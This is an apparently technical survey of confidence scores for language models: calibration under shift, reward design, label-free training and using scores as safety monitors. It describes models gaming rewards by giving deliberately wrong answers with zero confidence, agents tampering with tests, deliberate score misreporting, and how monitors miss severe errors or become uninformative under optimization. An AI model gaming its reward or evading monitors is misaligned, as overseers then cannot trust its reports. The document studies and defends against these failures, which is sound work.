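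Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured such effects for eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters, using 12 settings that combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. Their method returns a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, the set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when they calibrated the method under those same settings. When they calibrated it under each of the other 11 settings instead, the rate averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case.

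The damage varied widely. On common-sense questions, the average fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%, and on a set of phone commands it stayed within a few points of the target. The grid included temperatures up to 2.0, so some mismatches were larger than most operators would create. The published averages do not separate the effects of precision and temperature, because both varied across the calibration settings. The audit measured sets of answers, not selective risk, but it shows that a threshold can fail even when the questions and the trained model stay the same.

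Changing the prompt can do as much harm. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a 10% error limit and then reworded the prompt. A more formal wording left selective risk at 7.8%, but a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 20.3%. Recalibrating on answers to the step-by-step prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

Probes depend on the prompt too. Poulis and colleagues found that for simple facts, a probe trained on bare statements was almost orthogonal to one trained on statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?"

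### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Several recent methods are designed to keep scores calibrated on new questions. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The first estimate should match the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second should match whether the answer given is right. Training used only mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives results for the second estimate, including on three sets of unfamiliar questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (obscure facts).

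| Test set | 7B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | 30B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.028 | 0.81 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.093 | 0.59 | 58% | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.082 | 0.81 | 57% | 0.111 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.296 | 0.67 | 5% | 0.399 | 0.67 |

CALIBER had lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the other methods compared on GPQA and TriviaQA. But the smaller model's result on GPQA is less useful than its ECE suggests, because its Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would get by stating its average accuracy for every answer. On SimpleQA, where almost every answer is wrong, calibration errors are at least about ten times as large as in mathematics. An operator would need labels to detect this, because a stated confidence of 35% looks the same whether the model is right 35% of the time or 5%.

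Another approach is to recalibrate on new questions without knowing their answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, have a model answer each calibration question twice and record whether the two answers agree. They train a small predictor to estimate agreement from the model's internal state, then adjust the predictor's output using separate questions. In use, the system needs only one answer per question.

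One paper tested what happens when the calibration questions come from a different source than the test questions. The table compares the paper's method with token probabilities.

| Change | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, adjusted token probabilities | ECE, trained agreement predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Between mathematics datasets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
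| Between question-answering datasets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

Adjusting the token probabilities without training a predictor gave the lowest error of the label-free methods when calibration and test questions came from the same dataset. When the method was calibrated on one mathematics dataset and tested on another, it did worse than leaving the probabilities alone. Its guarantee also no longer holds when the questions change. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers how often the model's answers agree, not whether they are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten will get a score near 0.9.

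*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes SECL, a program that adapts the model while it is in use. SECL monitors how spread out the model's output probabilities are. When the spread rises enough to suggest new kinds of questions, SECL trains a small set of added weights over the next 50 questions, without any labels. This training moves the model's stated confidence toward a version of P(True) that compares the answer with alternatives.

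On a stream of 2,000 questions from four datasets, SECL cut ECE by 56% to 78% for the four models tested. But AUROC fell for three of them, in one case from 0.600 to 0.521, so those models' scores became better calibrated but worse at ranking answers. The reduction in ECE also depended on the order of the datasets. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ECE fell from 0.225 to 0.083 in the original order but only to 0.189 in reverse.

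SECL's results depend on the signal it trains on. When Hedna and colleagues replaced P(True) with agreement among ten answers, training raised the ECE of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.170 to 0.432. Zollo and colleagues found agreement useful for reasoning models, so whether it tracks correctness seems to depend on the model and the questions. An operator should check this on a labelled sample before relying on agreement. SECL also keeps changing the model, so a threshold certified one day may not be valid the next.

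### Thresholds that do not carry over

Salem and colleagues also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, again with a 10% error limit. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the system accepted 29% of answers on the easier ARC-Challenge when the threshold was calibrated on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 70% when it was calibrated on ARC-Challenge. For their other two models, no usable threshold transferred, and the system answered nothing.

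They could not certify any threshold when transferring from one set of general-knowledge questions (NQ Open) to another (TriviaQA). They conclude that the two datasets are incompatible for transfer. But calibrating on up to 500 labelled TriviaQA questions alone also failed, so transfer cannot be the only problem. The models may have made too many errors on TriviaQA, or their scores may have ranked answers too poorly, for any threshold to meet the limit.

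These failures waste the system's capacity but don't release wrong answers. The threshold for the reworded prompt failed dangerously, because the answers it accepted had twice the permitted error rate. Moving from hard questions to easier ones, such as from MMLU-Pro to ARC, is more likely to fail safely than moving from easy questions to hard ones.

### Remedies and what they assume

**Reweighting** reuses the old labels but gives more weight to cases that are more common in the new setting. The weight is the density ratio, which is the frequency of a type of case now divided by its frequency in calibration. Suppose the calibration set has 100 accepted easy answers with a 2% error rate and 100 accepted hard ones with a 12% error rate, for an average of 7%. If 80% of accepted answers are now hard, the weights are 0.4 for easy answers and 1.6 for hard ones, and the estimated selective risk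 is 10%. Because the weights are uneven, the 200 cases are about as informative as 147 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting old data assumes that the error rate for each type of question has not changed and that the old data includes every type in the new data. An updated model usually violates the first assumption, and a new kind of task violates the second. With Llama, reweighting the MMLU-Pro data raised coverage on ARC from 29% to 38%, but the datasets differ in more than their mix of questions, so the weights alone cannot justify a guarantee. Separate thresholds for easy and hard questions rely on similar assumptions, and the system must also classify each new question as easy or hard.

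**Labelled samples from the new setting** need the fewest assumptions, mainly that the sample represents future cases. For Llama on ARC, coverage depended on the number of labelled ARC questions as follows:

| Labelled ARC questions | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |

Twenty-five questions are too few to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, because that takes at least 29 accepted answers, all correct. Adding the old MMLU-Pro data to 500 ARC questions reduced coverage to 42%, so using old data from a different task can be worse than leaving it out.

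**Adaptive conformal methods** adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive. Doula and Mühlhäuser cite a version that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021 for data that drift over time. With a 5% error target, such a method might raise the acceptance threshold by 0.0095 after each accepted error and lower it by 0.0005 after each accepted right answer. These changes cancel out when one in 20 accepted answers is wrong. The method needs quick feedback on whether each accepted answer was right. It also controls only the long-run average error rate, so a week with many errors can be offset by several weeks with few. If the threshold rises above every score, the system accepts nothing and gets no more feedback, so the operator has to keep checking some rejected answers.

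**Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs** means withholding an answer when the model's internal state is far from those in the calibration data. This could plausibly work for new kinds of task, because most datasets formed separate clusters in Azizian and colleagues' plots, and the differences between tasks were larger than those between right and wrong answers. But it works only if whatever makes the score unreliable also moves the internal state away from the calibration data, so it may miss harder questions of a familiar kind.

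**Calibrating under every planned setting** works when the operator can list the settings in advance. Doula and Mühlhäuser used the most cautious threshold across their 12 settings, which restored the 90% target in nearly all cases but returned larger sets of answers. The strictest acceptance threshold is not always safe, because a stricter threshold can raise selective risk. The operator should test the chosen value under each setting.

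### A working procedure

If the model or its settings change, the old questions still represent what users ask. The operator can rerun them, grade the new answers against the known solutions and recalibrate, as long as the head wasn't trained on those questions. If users' questions change, the operator has to collect and label new ones.

| Change | What to label | What to refit |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of known question types | Nothing, if each type has its own tested threshold; otherwise a sample of the new mix | Threshold |
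| Harder questions than any in calibration | New questions | Threshold, and the head if its ranking has worsened |
| New kind of task | New questions | Head and threshold |
| Updated model | New answers to old questions | Head and threshold |
| New prompt, temperature or precision | New answers to old questions | Threshold, and the head if its ranking has worsened |

Vendors may change a model without notice. Weekly tests on a fixed set of questions with known answers can reveal such changes, if the vendor gives access to the data used to calculate the score.

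Between these checks, the operator can monitor coverage, the distribution of scores, answer length, the spread of output probabilities and the distance from the calibration data, none of which requires labels. Coverage is especially informative if the head's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers are stable. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the model's accuracy is (coverage − 0.1) / 0.8. A fall in coverage from 74% to 68% then means that accuracy has fallen from 80% to about 73% and selective risk has risen from 2.7% to 4.0%. Over 1,000 cases, a fall in coverage of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

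But steady coverage does not prove that the system is safe. Suppose accuracy drops to 20% and the head, on unfamiliar questions, starts accepting 70% of wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, it then accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 56 of the 80 wrong ones. Coverage is still 74%, but selective risk is 76%. SECL's change detector has a similar weakness. It responds only when the output probabilities become more spread out, so it would miss new questions on which the model is confidently wrong. Unlabelled signals can reveal a problem, but confirming that the system is safe requires labels, so the operator should also continuously grade a random sample of accepted answers.

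After an alarm or a planned change, the system should stop relying on the score until the operator has tested it again. If the score decides when to stop computing, the system should run the full computation on every question until then. If the score decides whether to release an answer, the system should instead rely on an outside check or a person, or give no answer.

Each recalibration also risks certifying a bad threshold. If that risk is up to 5% per test, ten independent recalibrations in a year have up to a 40% chance of certifying at least one bad threshold. An operator who expects frequent updates should use a stricter confidence level for each test and plan to collect the extra labels this requires.

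## Incentives to game the score, and how to remove them

A score can become unreliable by accident when the questions or settings are new, but training can make it unreliable systematically. If the training process uses the score, it pushes the model toward whatever raises the score, even when the answers don't improve.

### How training pressure reaches the score

In joint training, the gradient of the head's loss also updates the main network unless the developer blocks it. This gradient doesn't directly push the network toward wrong answers, because it can only move the score toward the right-or-wrong label, not change the label.

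Reinforcement learning has no such protection, because it rewards the whole output, including the answer. If the model is rewarded for accurate scores, it can increase its reward by judging its answers better or by giving answers that are easier to judge.

The score can also select the next round's training data. In a hypothetical case, half of a model's answers are right, and 5% contain one type of mistake that the head always accepts. The head also accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects all the other wrong ones. The developer trains the next model on the accepted answers, and it reproduces their mix, so it is right 90% of the time and makes the mistake 10% of the time. Each further round drops a tenth of the right answers and none of the mistakes. After ten rounds in total, accuracy has fallen to 78%, while the head's acceptance rate has risen from 91% to 92%. Wu and Raghunathan (2026)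 likewise warn in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that self-training fails when bad self-generated data enter the training set.

A penalty on computation can distort the score too. Suppose a loop stops only when the score reaches 0.95, and each pass reduces the reward by 0.01. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and ten more passes would only raise that to 65%, stopping now gives a higher expected reward. Training therefore pushes the score up to 0.95 when it should be 0.6. Using a separate output to decide when to stop avoids this, as long as the correctness score is trained only on correctness labels.

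None of these routes requires the model to have any intent to raise the score. Training reinforces whatever behavior got more reward, even if the model has no information that anyone uses the score.

Scores can get worse even when training doesn't use them. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, followed two image classifiers and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through ordinary training on labelled examples. The calibration error of the output probabilities fell to its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. A score that gets worse during training is therefore weak evidence of gaming.

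### When a wrong answer pays

Suppose a model gives an answer and states a confidence c, and its reward is −(c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning that for any given answer, the best c is the true probability of being right. But the model also chooses the answer, so it can earn the highest possible reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with c = 0. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right, stated as c = 0.6, earns −0.16 if right and −0.36 if wrong, for an average of 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24.

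Adding y to the reward −(c − y)², where c is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with c = 0 still earns 0. An honest attempt, with probability p of being right and c = p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is above 0 whenever p is. Adding a constant instead, as in 1 − (c − y)², leaves the incentive in place because it raises both rewards by 1.

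If the calibration term has too much weight, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. When that term counts double, an honest attempt earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative for p below 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with c = 0 always earns 0. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt.

| Chance of being right | −(c − y)² | y − (c − y)² | y − 2(c − y)² |
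|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

If the calibration term has weight k, giving up yields a higher expected score than trying whenever the model's chance of answering correctly, p, is below 1 − 1/k. At k = 4, that includes every question on which the model has less than a 75% chance.

A model can game the score by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. A calibration test won't detect this, because the stated confidence is accurate.

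### Rewards that remove the incentive

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards rule it out. They write f(c) for the reward of a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward of a wrong one. A reward is non-hackable if it has three properties:

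- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward.
- Under honest reporting, a better chance of being right earns more.

Their strict definition requires all three in full, while a weak version allows ties. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one meets only the weak version, because it gives the model no reason to state one confidence level over another.

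The weak version holds exactly when there is a function h(c) that is never positive, with

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c = h(c) and f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f(0) and g(0) are the limits as c approaches 0. If h is negative everywhere, the strict version holds as well.

The first part makes honesty optimal. The expected reward is p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c), and its slope with respect to c is (c − p) × h(c). The slope is never negative when c is below p and never positive when c is above p, so the expected reward peaks at c = p.

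The second part makes effort worthwhile. Under honest reporting, the expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls with confidence, this gap is smallest at zero confidence, so a developer only has to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there. For the reward y − k(c − y)², a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1.

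Tan and colleagues also show how to construct such rewards, starting from a quiz. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only with a chance above t. At t = 0.8, for example, a wrong answer costs 4. The developer chooses a weight w(t) for each threshold and adds up the quiz results for every threshold below the stated confidence:

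f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t / (1 − t) dt

Any continuous, nonnegative weight works if the first integral is finite. A weight of 2(1 − t) gives back y − (c − y)². A weight of 1 everywhere gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer then grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. A developer whose system accepts answers at 0.95 could put more weight near that value.

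### What the rewards did in training

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward on mathematics (BigMath and DeepMath) and on questions about supplied texts (HotpotQA). For a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two of the texts at random, which made some questions much harder. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
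|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| −(c − y)² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| y − 2(c − y)² | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| y − (c − y)² | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| c if right, c + ln(1 − c) if wrong | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

On every dataset, the model stopped giving right answers with the calibration term alone. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the double weight, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy questions of modified HotpotQA and more than half on the hard ones. This fits an incentive that applies only where the chance of success is low.

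The theory doesn't predict every result. The double weight wiped out accuracy on all of DeepMath but did almost no harm on BigMath, although hard BigMath questions should have created the same incentive. One possible explanation for the DeepMath result is that the incentive depends on the model's chance of answering correctly at that point in training. If the model starts out below 50% on most questions, giving up earns a higher score than trying before it has learned to do better. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the gaming occurs.

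A non-hackable reward can also train badly for other reasons. The last reward in the table satisfies the strict definition, but models trained with it scored 20 points lower on easy DeepMath questions than models trained on correctness (y) alone. Tan and colleagues had expected this reward to favour underconfidence, and it did produce less overconfident models than training on correctness alone. That may be useful in a system that releases answers, but the loss of accuracy on DeepMath was large.

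Limiting the range of the confidence c can fix logarithmic rewards. Adding ln(c) to the reward for a right answer very heavily penalizes right answers given with low confidence, and the model gamed such a reward on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA. With a much smaller weight on the logarithm, the incentive to game the reward remained only for confidences below about 0.5%, and accuracy held up. Preventing c from falling below that level would remove the remaining incentive.

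### Confidence as the reward

Computing any of the non-hackable rewards above requires knowing whether the answer is right. A developer without an answer key can instead reward the model's confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response.

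Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of raising a model's self-certainty. Direct optimization adjusts the weights along the gradient of self-certainty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, as the model became more certain without solving problems any better. Intuitor instead samples several responses to each problem, usually seven, and makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. It uses the score only to determine which responses to reinforce, and no gradient passes through the score.

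This was more stable. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH problems without seeing any answers, compared with 63.6% when an answer key supplied the reward. The trained model's self-certainty also separated right from wrong answers better. But it was higher than before training for both right and wrong answers, so a threshold set before training could accept more wrong answers afterwards.

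Training stability depended on which model calculated the self-certainty reward. When a frozen copy of the original model did, the model in training learned within about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the reward, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. In the same comparison, accuracy did not collapse when the model in training calculated its own self-certainty.

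With the original settings, training collapsed at the start for larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model already tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and training made this worse. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 responses per problem fixed this. The experiments were also short, since one pass through the 7,500 training problems takes only about 59 updates at the usual batch size.

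### Longer training without labels

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran longer tests in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used five rewards that need no labels, including self-certainty and agreement with the model's own majority vote. Under majority voting, accuracy at first kept up with that of a model trained on true answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Performance eventually degraded in nearly every setting they tried, and the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

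The rewards failed in different ways. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy (low uncertainty per token) made the model repeat itself.

He et al. explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training makes a model's most common answer more common, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives that answer to a problem 60% of the time, and each round of training doubles the answer's odds. The model then gives it 75% of the time after one round and 98% after five. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only 3.

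Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. In one run, the majority answer was wrong for nearly all 32 training problems. The model became certain of those wrong answers, yet it improved on other benchmarks. Good results on new problems are therefore weak evidence about the scores on the training problems.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for why the number of problems matters. Parameters that matter for only one problem receive a small share of the training signal, and that share shrinks as the number of problems grows. A parameter that shifts all answers in the same direction, such as a preference for one particular number, receives signal from every problem. With more problems, each answer takes longer to settle, which gives the shared preference more time to take over.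 In Ding's simplest model, the number of problems at which the preference takes over is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the shared influence, so halving λ allows about four times as many problems before this happens.

Ding tested the idea in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A bonus for varied answers across each batch stopped the model from favouring one answer. But the instability then moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still fell, so monitoring the variety of answers is not enough.

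### Rewards for accurate self-grading

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs in ordinary language, for which there is no simple answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their proof generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-grading part of the reward. The verifier gives the proof a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the generator states its own grade s′:

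reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here m is the rating of the generator's written self-analysis. With m = 1, a correct proof with an accurate grade earns 1, a worthless proof with an accurate grade earns 0.24, and a worthless proof graded as perfect earns 0. The generator therefore earns more by admitting a flaw than by hiding it, and more still by fixing it.

A model gains nothing by giving up under this formula. Suppose a proof is either correct, with probability p, or worthless. If the model grades its own proof 0, a real attempt scores 0.24 + 0.52p on average, while a deliberately worthless proof scores 0.24. But the formula is not a proper scoring rule. The model maximizes its expected score by grading its proof 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below, so an operator can't read the grade as a probability without calibrating it first.

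The verifier originally earned its reward by matching mathematicians' scores, so it could earn the full reward for giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws. Shao and colleagues used experts' ratings to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the flaws listed in the verifier's analysis exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of these analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, this rise is not independent evidence that the analyses improved, because the verifier was trained to raise those ratings.

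In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' labels. The program generated several analyses of each proof, had the meta-verifier check any flaws they reported, and labelled the proof correct if no reported flaw held up. If every analysis misses a proof's flaws, the program wrongly labels it correct. The stronger evidence comes from mathematicians who graded the final system's proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

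Training one model to both solve problems and judge solutions can create new loopholes. Singh and colleagues did this for programming, rewarding scores close to the truth (0 or 1), and found two. In one, the model gave every program a middling score. They responded by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth. This pushes the model to commit to a high or low score, but a score of 0.6 gets no reward even when it is the model's honest estimate, so the scores can no longer be read as probabilities. In the other, the model wrote empty programs because they were easy to judge as wrong. Singh and colleagues stopped this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

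Self-checking can still be a better reward than confidence when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models built arithmetic expressions to reach a target number and then judged their own results. The reward became less accurate around training step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judging, but its accuracy then recovered. The share of correct solutions kept rising. For the base model, this worked with only one of two judging prompts.

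### Deliberate misreporting

A model might also report a false score on purpose, for example to get an answer released. None of the experiments above supports this separate hypothesis. In each, the reward explains the behaviour without any plan on the model's part. When the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, its score was accurate.

To show that a model misreports deliberately, a researcher would have to show that the model has information that its answer is wrong, and that its score changes with the score's consequences while the question and answer stay the same. The researcher could tell the model in some runs that high scores lead to release of the answer, and in others that nobody will use the scores. If the scores differed, the researcher would still need to check for simpler causes, since Salem and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can change selective risk by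 itself. If earlier training rewarded high scores in similar prompts, the model may also only be repeating what training reinforced.

### Defences and their limits

Blocking the head's gradient keeps the head's loss from reshaping the network. But if the developer uses the score as a reward or to select training data, the answers still adapt to it, even though no gradient passes through the head.

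Labels from outside the model, such as those from an answer key, a test suite or a person, are the strongest defence because the model can't raise them by becoming more confident. Wu and Raghunathan had a copy of a verifier criticize each attempt with the reference solution in view, then trained the verifier to produce the same criticism without it. With an untrained verifier, scores rose over repeated rounds of revision while accuracy stagnated. At the same coverage, accepted answers were about three to five times as likely to be correct with the trained verifier.

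They then froze the verifier and trained the generator, using the verifier's comments only as input. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right, so a favorable comment did not raise it by itself. On hard problems, the generator's accuracy on the first attempt, before any comments, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The method needs problems with known solutions, and errors in the labels would still distort the training.

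**Refitting on fresh outputs** keeps the head up to date as the model changes. Singh and colleagues found that a judge trained on the model's current programs did better than one trained on programs written before training began. But the new outputs need labels. Intuitor's self-updating score also stayed current as the model changed, but without labels nothing ties such a score to correctness.

**A second score that no one optimizes** can reveal a problem when the first score rises and the second doesn't. The second score could come from a probe on other layers or from a different model's judgement. The developer must keep it out of the reward, the selection of training data and the choice of which model version to keep. Optimizing a model against a monitor of its internal state can make that monitor uninformative. Comparing the two scores can still miss errors that both share.

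Audits of accepted answers measure the errors that matter most for release. Suppose 2% of accepted answers are wrong before training, and a person checks 200 accepted answers after each round, raising an alarm if nine or more are wrong. This audit would detect a rise to 5% about two-thirds of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time if the error rate hadn't changed.

An audit of accepted answers can't detect a model that has learned to submit blanks instead of attempting the question. The blanks have a confidence of 0, so the system rejects them, and the accepted answers may look better than before. The developer also has to track coverage and check a sample of rejected answers for blanks that have replaced real attempts.

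## Using the score as a safety monitor

A correctness score can fail as a safety monitor even if nobody has gamed it. It is still attractive for this use because a small head takes almost no extra computation, it produces the score before the system releases an answer or acts, and a low score can trigger human review or a stronger check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes monitoring as detecting concerning behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review, but it cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

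*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives another reason to monitor a model's internal state. Developers can read a model's outputs and written reasoning, but more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A head that reads the internal state doesn't depend on what the model writes.

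Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 20,000 are wrong, and a head stops 60% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones for human review. People review only 61,000 actions, and the error rate among those that pass is 0.85%, down from 2% without the head. The head is therefore a useful monitor for ordinary mistakes. Whether it also prevents serious harm depends on what it was trained to predict and which errors it misses.

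### Correct answers can be harmful

A correctness head predicts whether an answer will match a label, so its score doesn't measure harm unless the label records it. Accurate instructions for making a poison are correct, so they can score high. An agent told to free disk space completes its task if it deletes the only backup, so a head trained on task completion can give that action a high score too. A misspelled name in an internal note is wrong but harmless, and may score low.

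In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads a language model's attention patterns, using different labels for errors and harm. For hallucinations, the labels marked which parts of a response the supplied text did not support. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model help with requests it should refuse, a grader measured how much the response helped with the harmful request. An accurate and complete answer to such a request therefore counts as a failure under the jailbreak labels, though it would count as a success under a correctness label. On models left out of training, the better of the monitor's two versions for each task had an average AUROC of 0.69 for hallucinations and 0.65 for jailbreaks.

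A model that cheats creates the same problem. If an agent passes its tests by tampering with them, and the test results are the labels, a head trained on those labels learns to give the cheating a high score. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting the cheating itself from an accompanying internal signal. These probes require examples of cheating, which correctness labels do not identify.

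A correctness head can still prevent harm caused by a mistake, such as a wrong drug dose, but it may miss the most harmful mistakes.

### Averages hide rare severe errors

Suppose 20 of the agent's 20,000 errors are severe, for example because they destroy data that nobody can recover. The head described above could produce these results:

| | All actions | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 980,000 | 49,000 | 931,000 |
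| Ordinary errors | 19,980 | 11,998 | 7,982 |
| Severe errors | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The head still stops 60% of all errors, but only 10% of the severe ones. Stopping 61,000 actions at random would catch 1.2 severe errors on average, so the head is hardly better than chance at catching them.

Selective risk would fall only from 0.852% to 0.850% if the head stopped all 20 severe errors instead of letting 18 pass. Calibration error and AUROC would also barely change, because only one in a thousand errors is severe. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen actions would probably not reveal the problem either, because it has an 82% chance of containing no severe errors.

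The operator can reveal the problem by weighting each error by the harm it does. If a severe error is as bad as 10,000 ordinary ones, the 18 severe errors that pass account for 96% of the remaining harm. However, the estimate of total harm then depends on a few cases, so it is very uncertain unless the test set is huge.

Raising the acceptance threshold is also unreliable. If an error is a million times as bad as a deferral, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.999999. Checking that scores are accurate at that level would take millions of labelled cases. The head may also give its highest score to some severe errors, which would then pass unless the threshold rejected every answer.

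### Why the error rates can't be multiplied

The share of all actions that are wrong and still pass is

P(wrong and passed) = P(wrong) × P(passed | wrong)

The last term is the probability that an action passes *given that* it is wrong. In the example, the product is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%, or 8,000 actions.

Using the monitor's overall error rate for the last term greatly underestimates how many wrong actions will pass. The head stops 49,000 right actions and passes 8,000 wrong ones, which makes 57,000 errors and an overall error rate of 5.7%. Multiplying that rate by the agent's 2% error rate predicts that 1,140 wrong actions will pass, about a seventh of the actual 8,000.

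A monitor that passes every action shows why the calculation is invalid. It is wrong only when the agent is, so its overall error rate is 2%. Multiplying 2% by 2% predicts that 400 wrong actions will pass, but all 20,000 do.

The probability of passing also has to be measured for the type of error in question. The head passes 40% of all errors but 90% of severe ones (18 of 20).

The benefit of adding a second monitor also depends on which errors it stops. Suppose it too stops 60% of all errors. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it reduces the 8,000 remaining errors to 3,200. If it stops exactly the same errors as the first, 8,000 remain. To find out which case is closer, the operator has to test the second monitor on errors that the first one passed.

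It is hard to make a monitor independent of the model it checks. A correctness head shares the model's internal state and tends to approve the model's confident errors. A separate monitoring model may not solve this. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. These monitors may share training data, and therefore mistakes, with the model they check.

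### Confident errors at strict limits

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studied confident errors in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medicine (MedicalQA).

One score in the study was semantic entropy. To calculate it, a program samples ten answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. But Qwen3-4B had near-zero entropy on many TriviaQA questions it got wrong, so no threshold can separate those errors from right answers with the same entropy.

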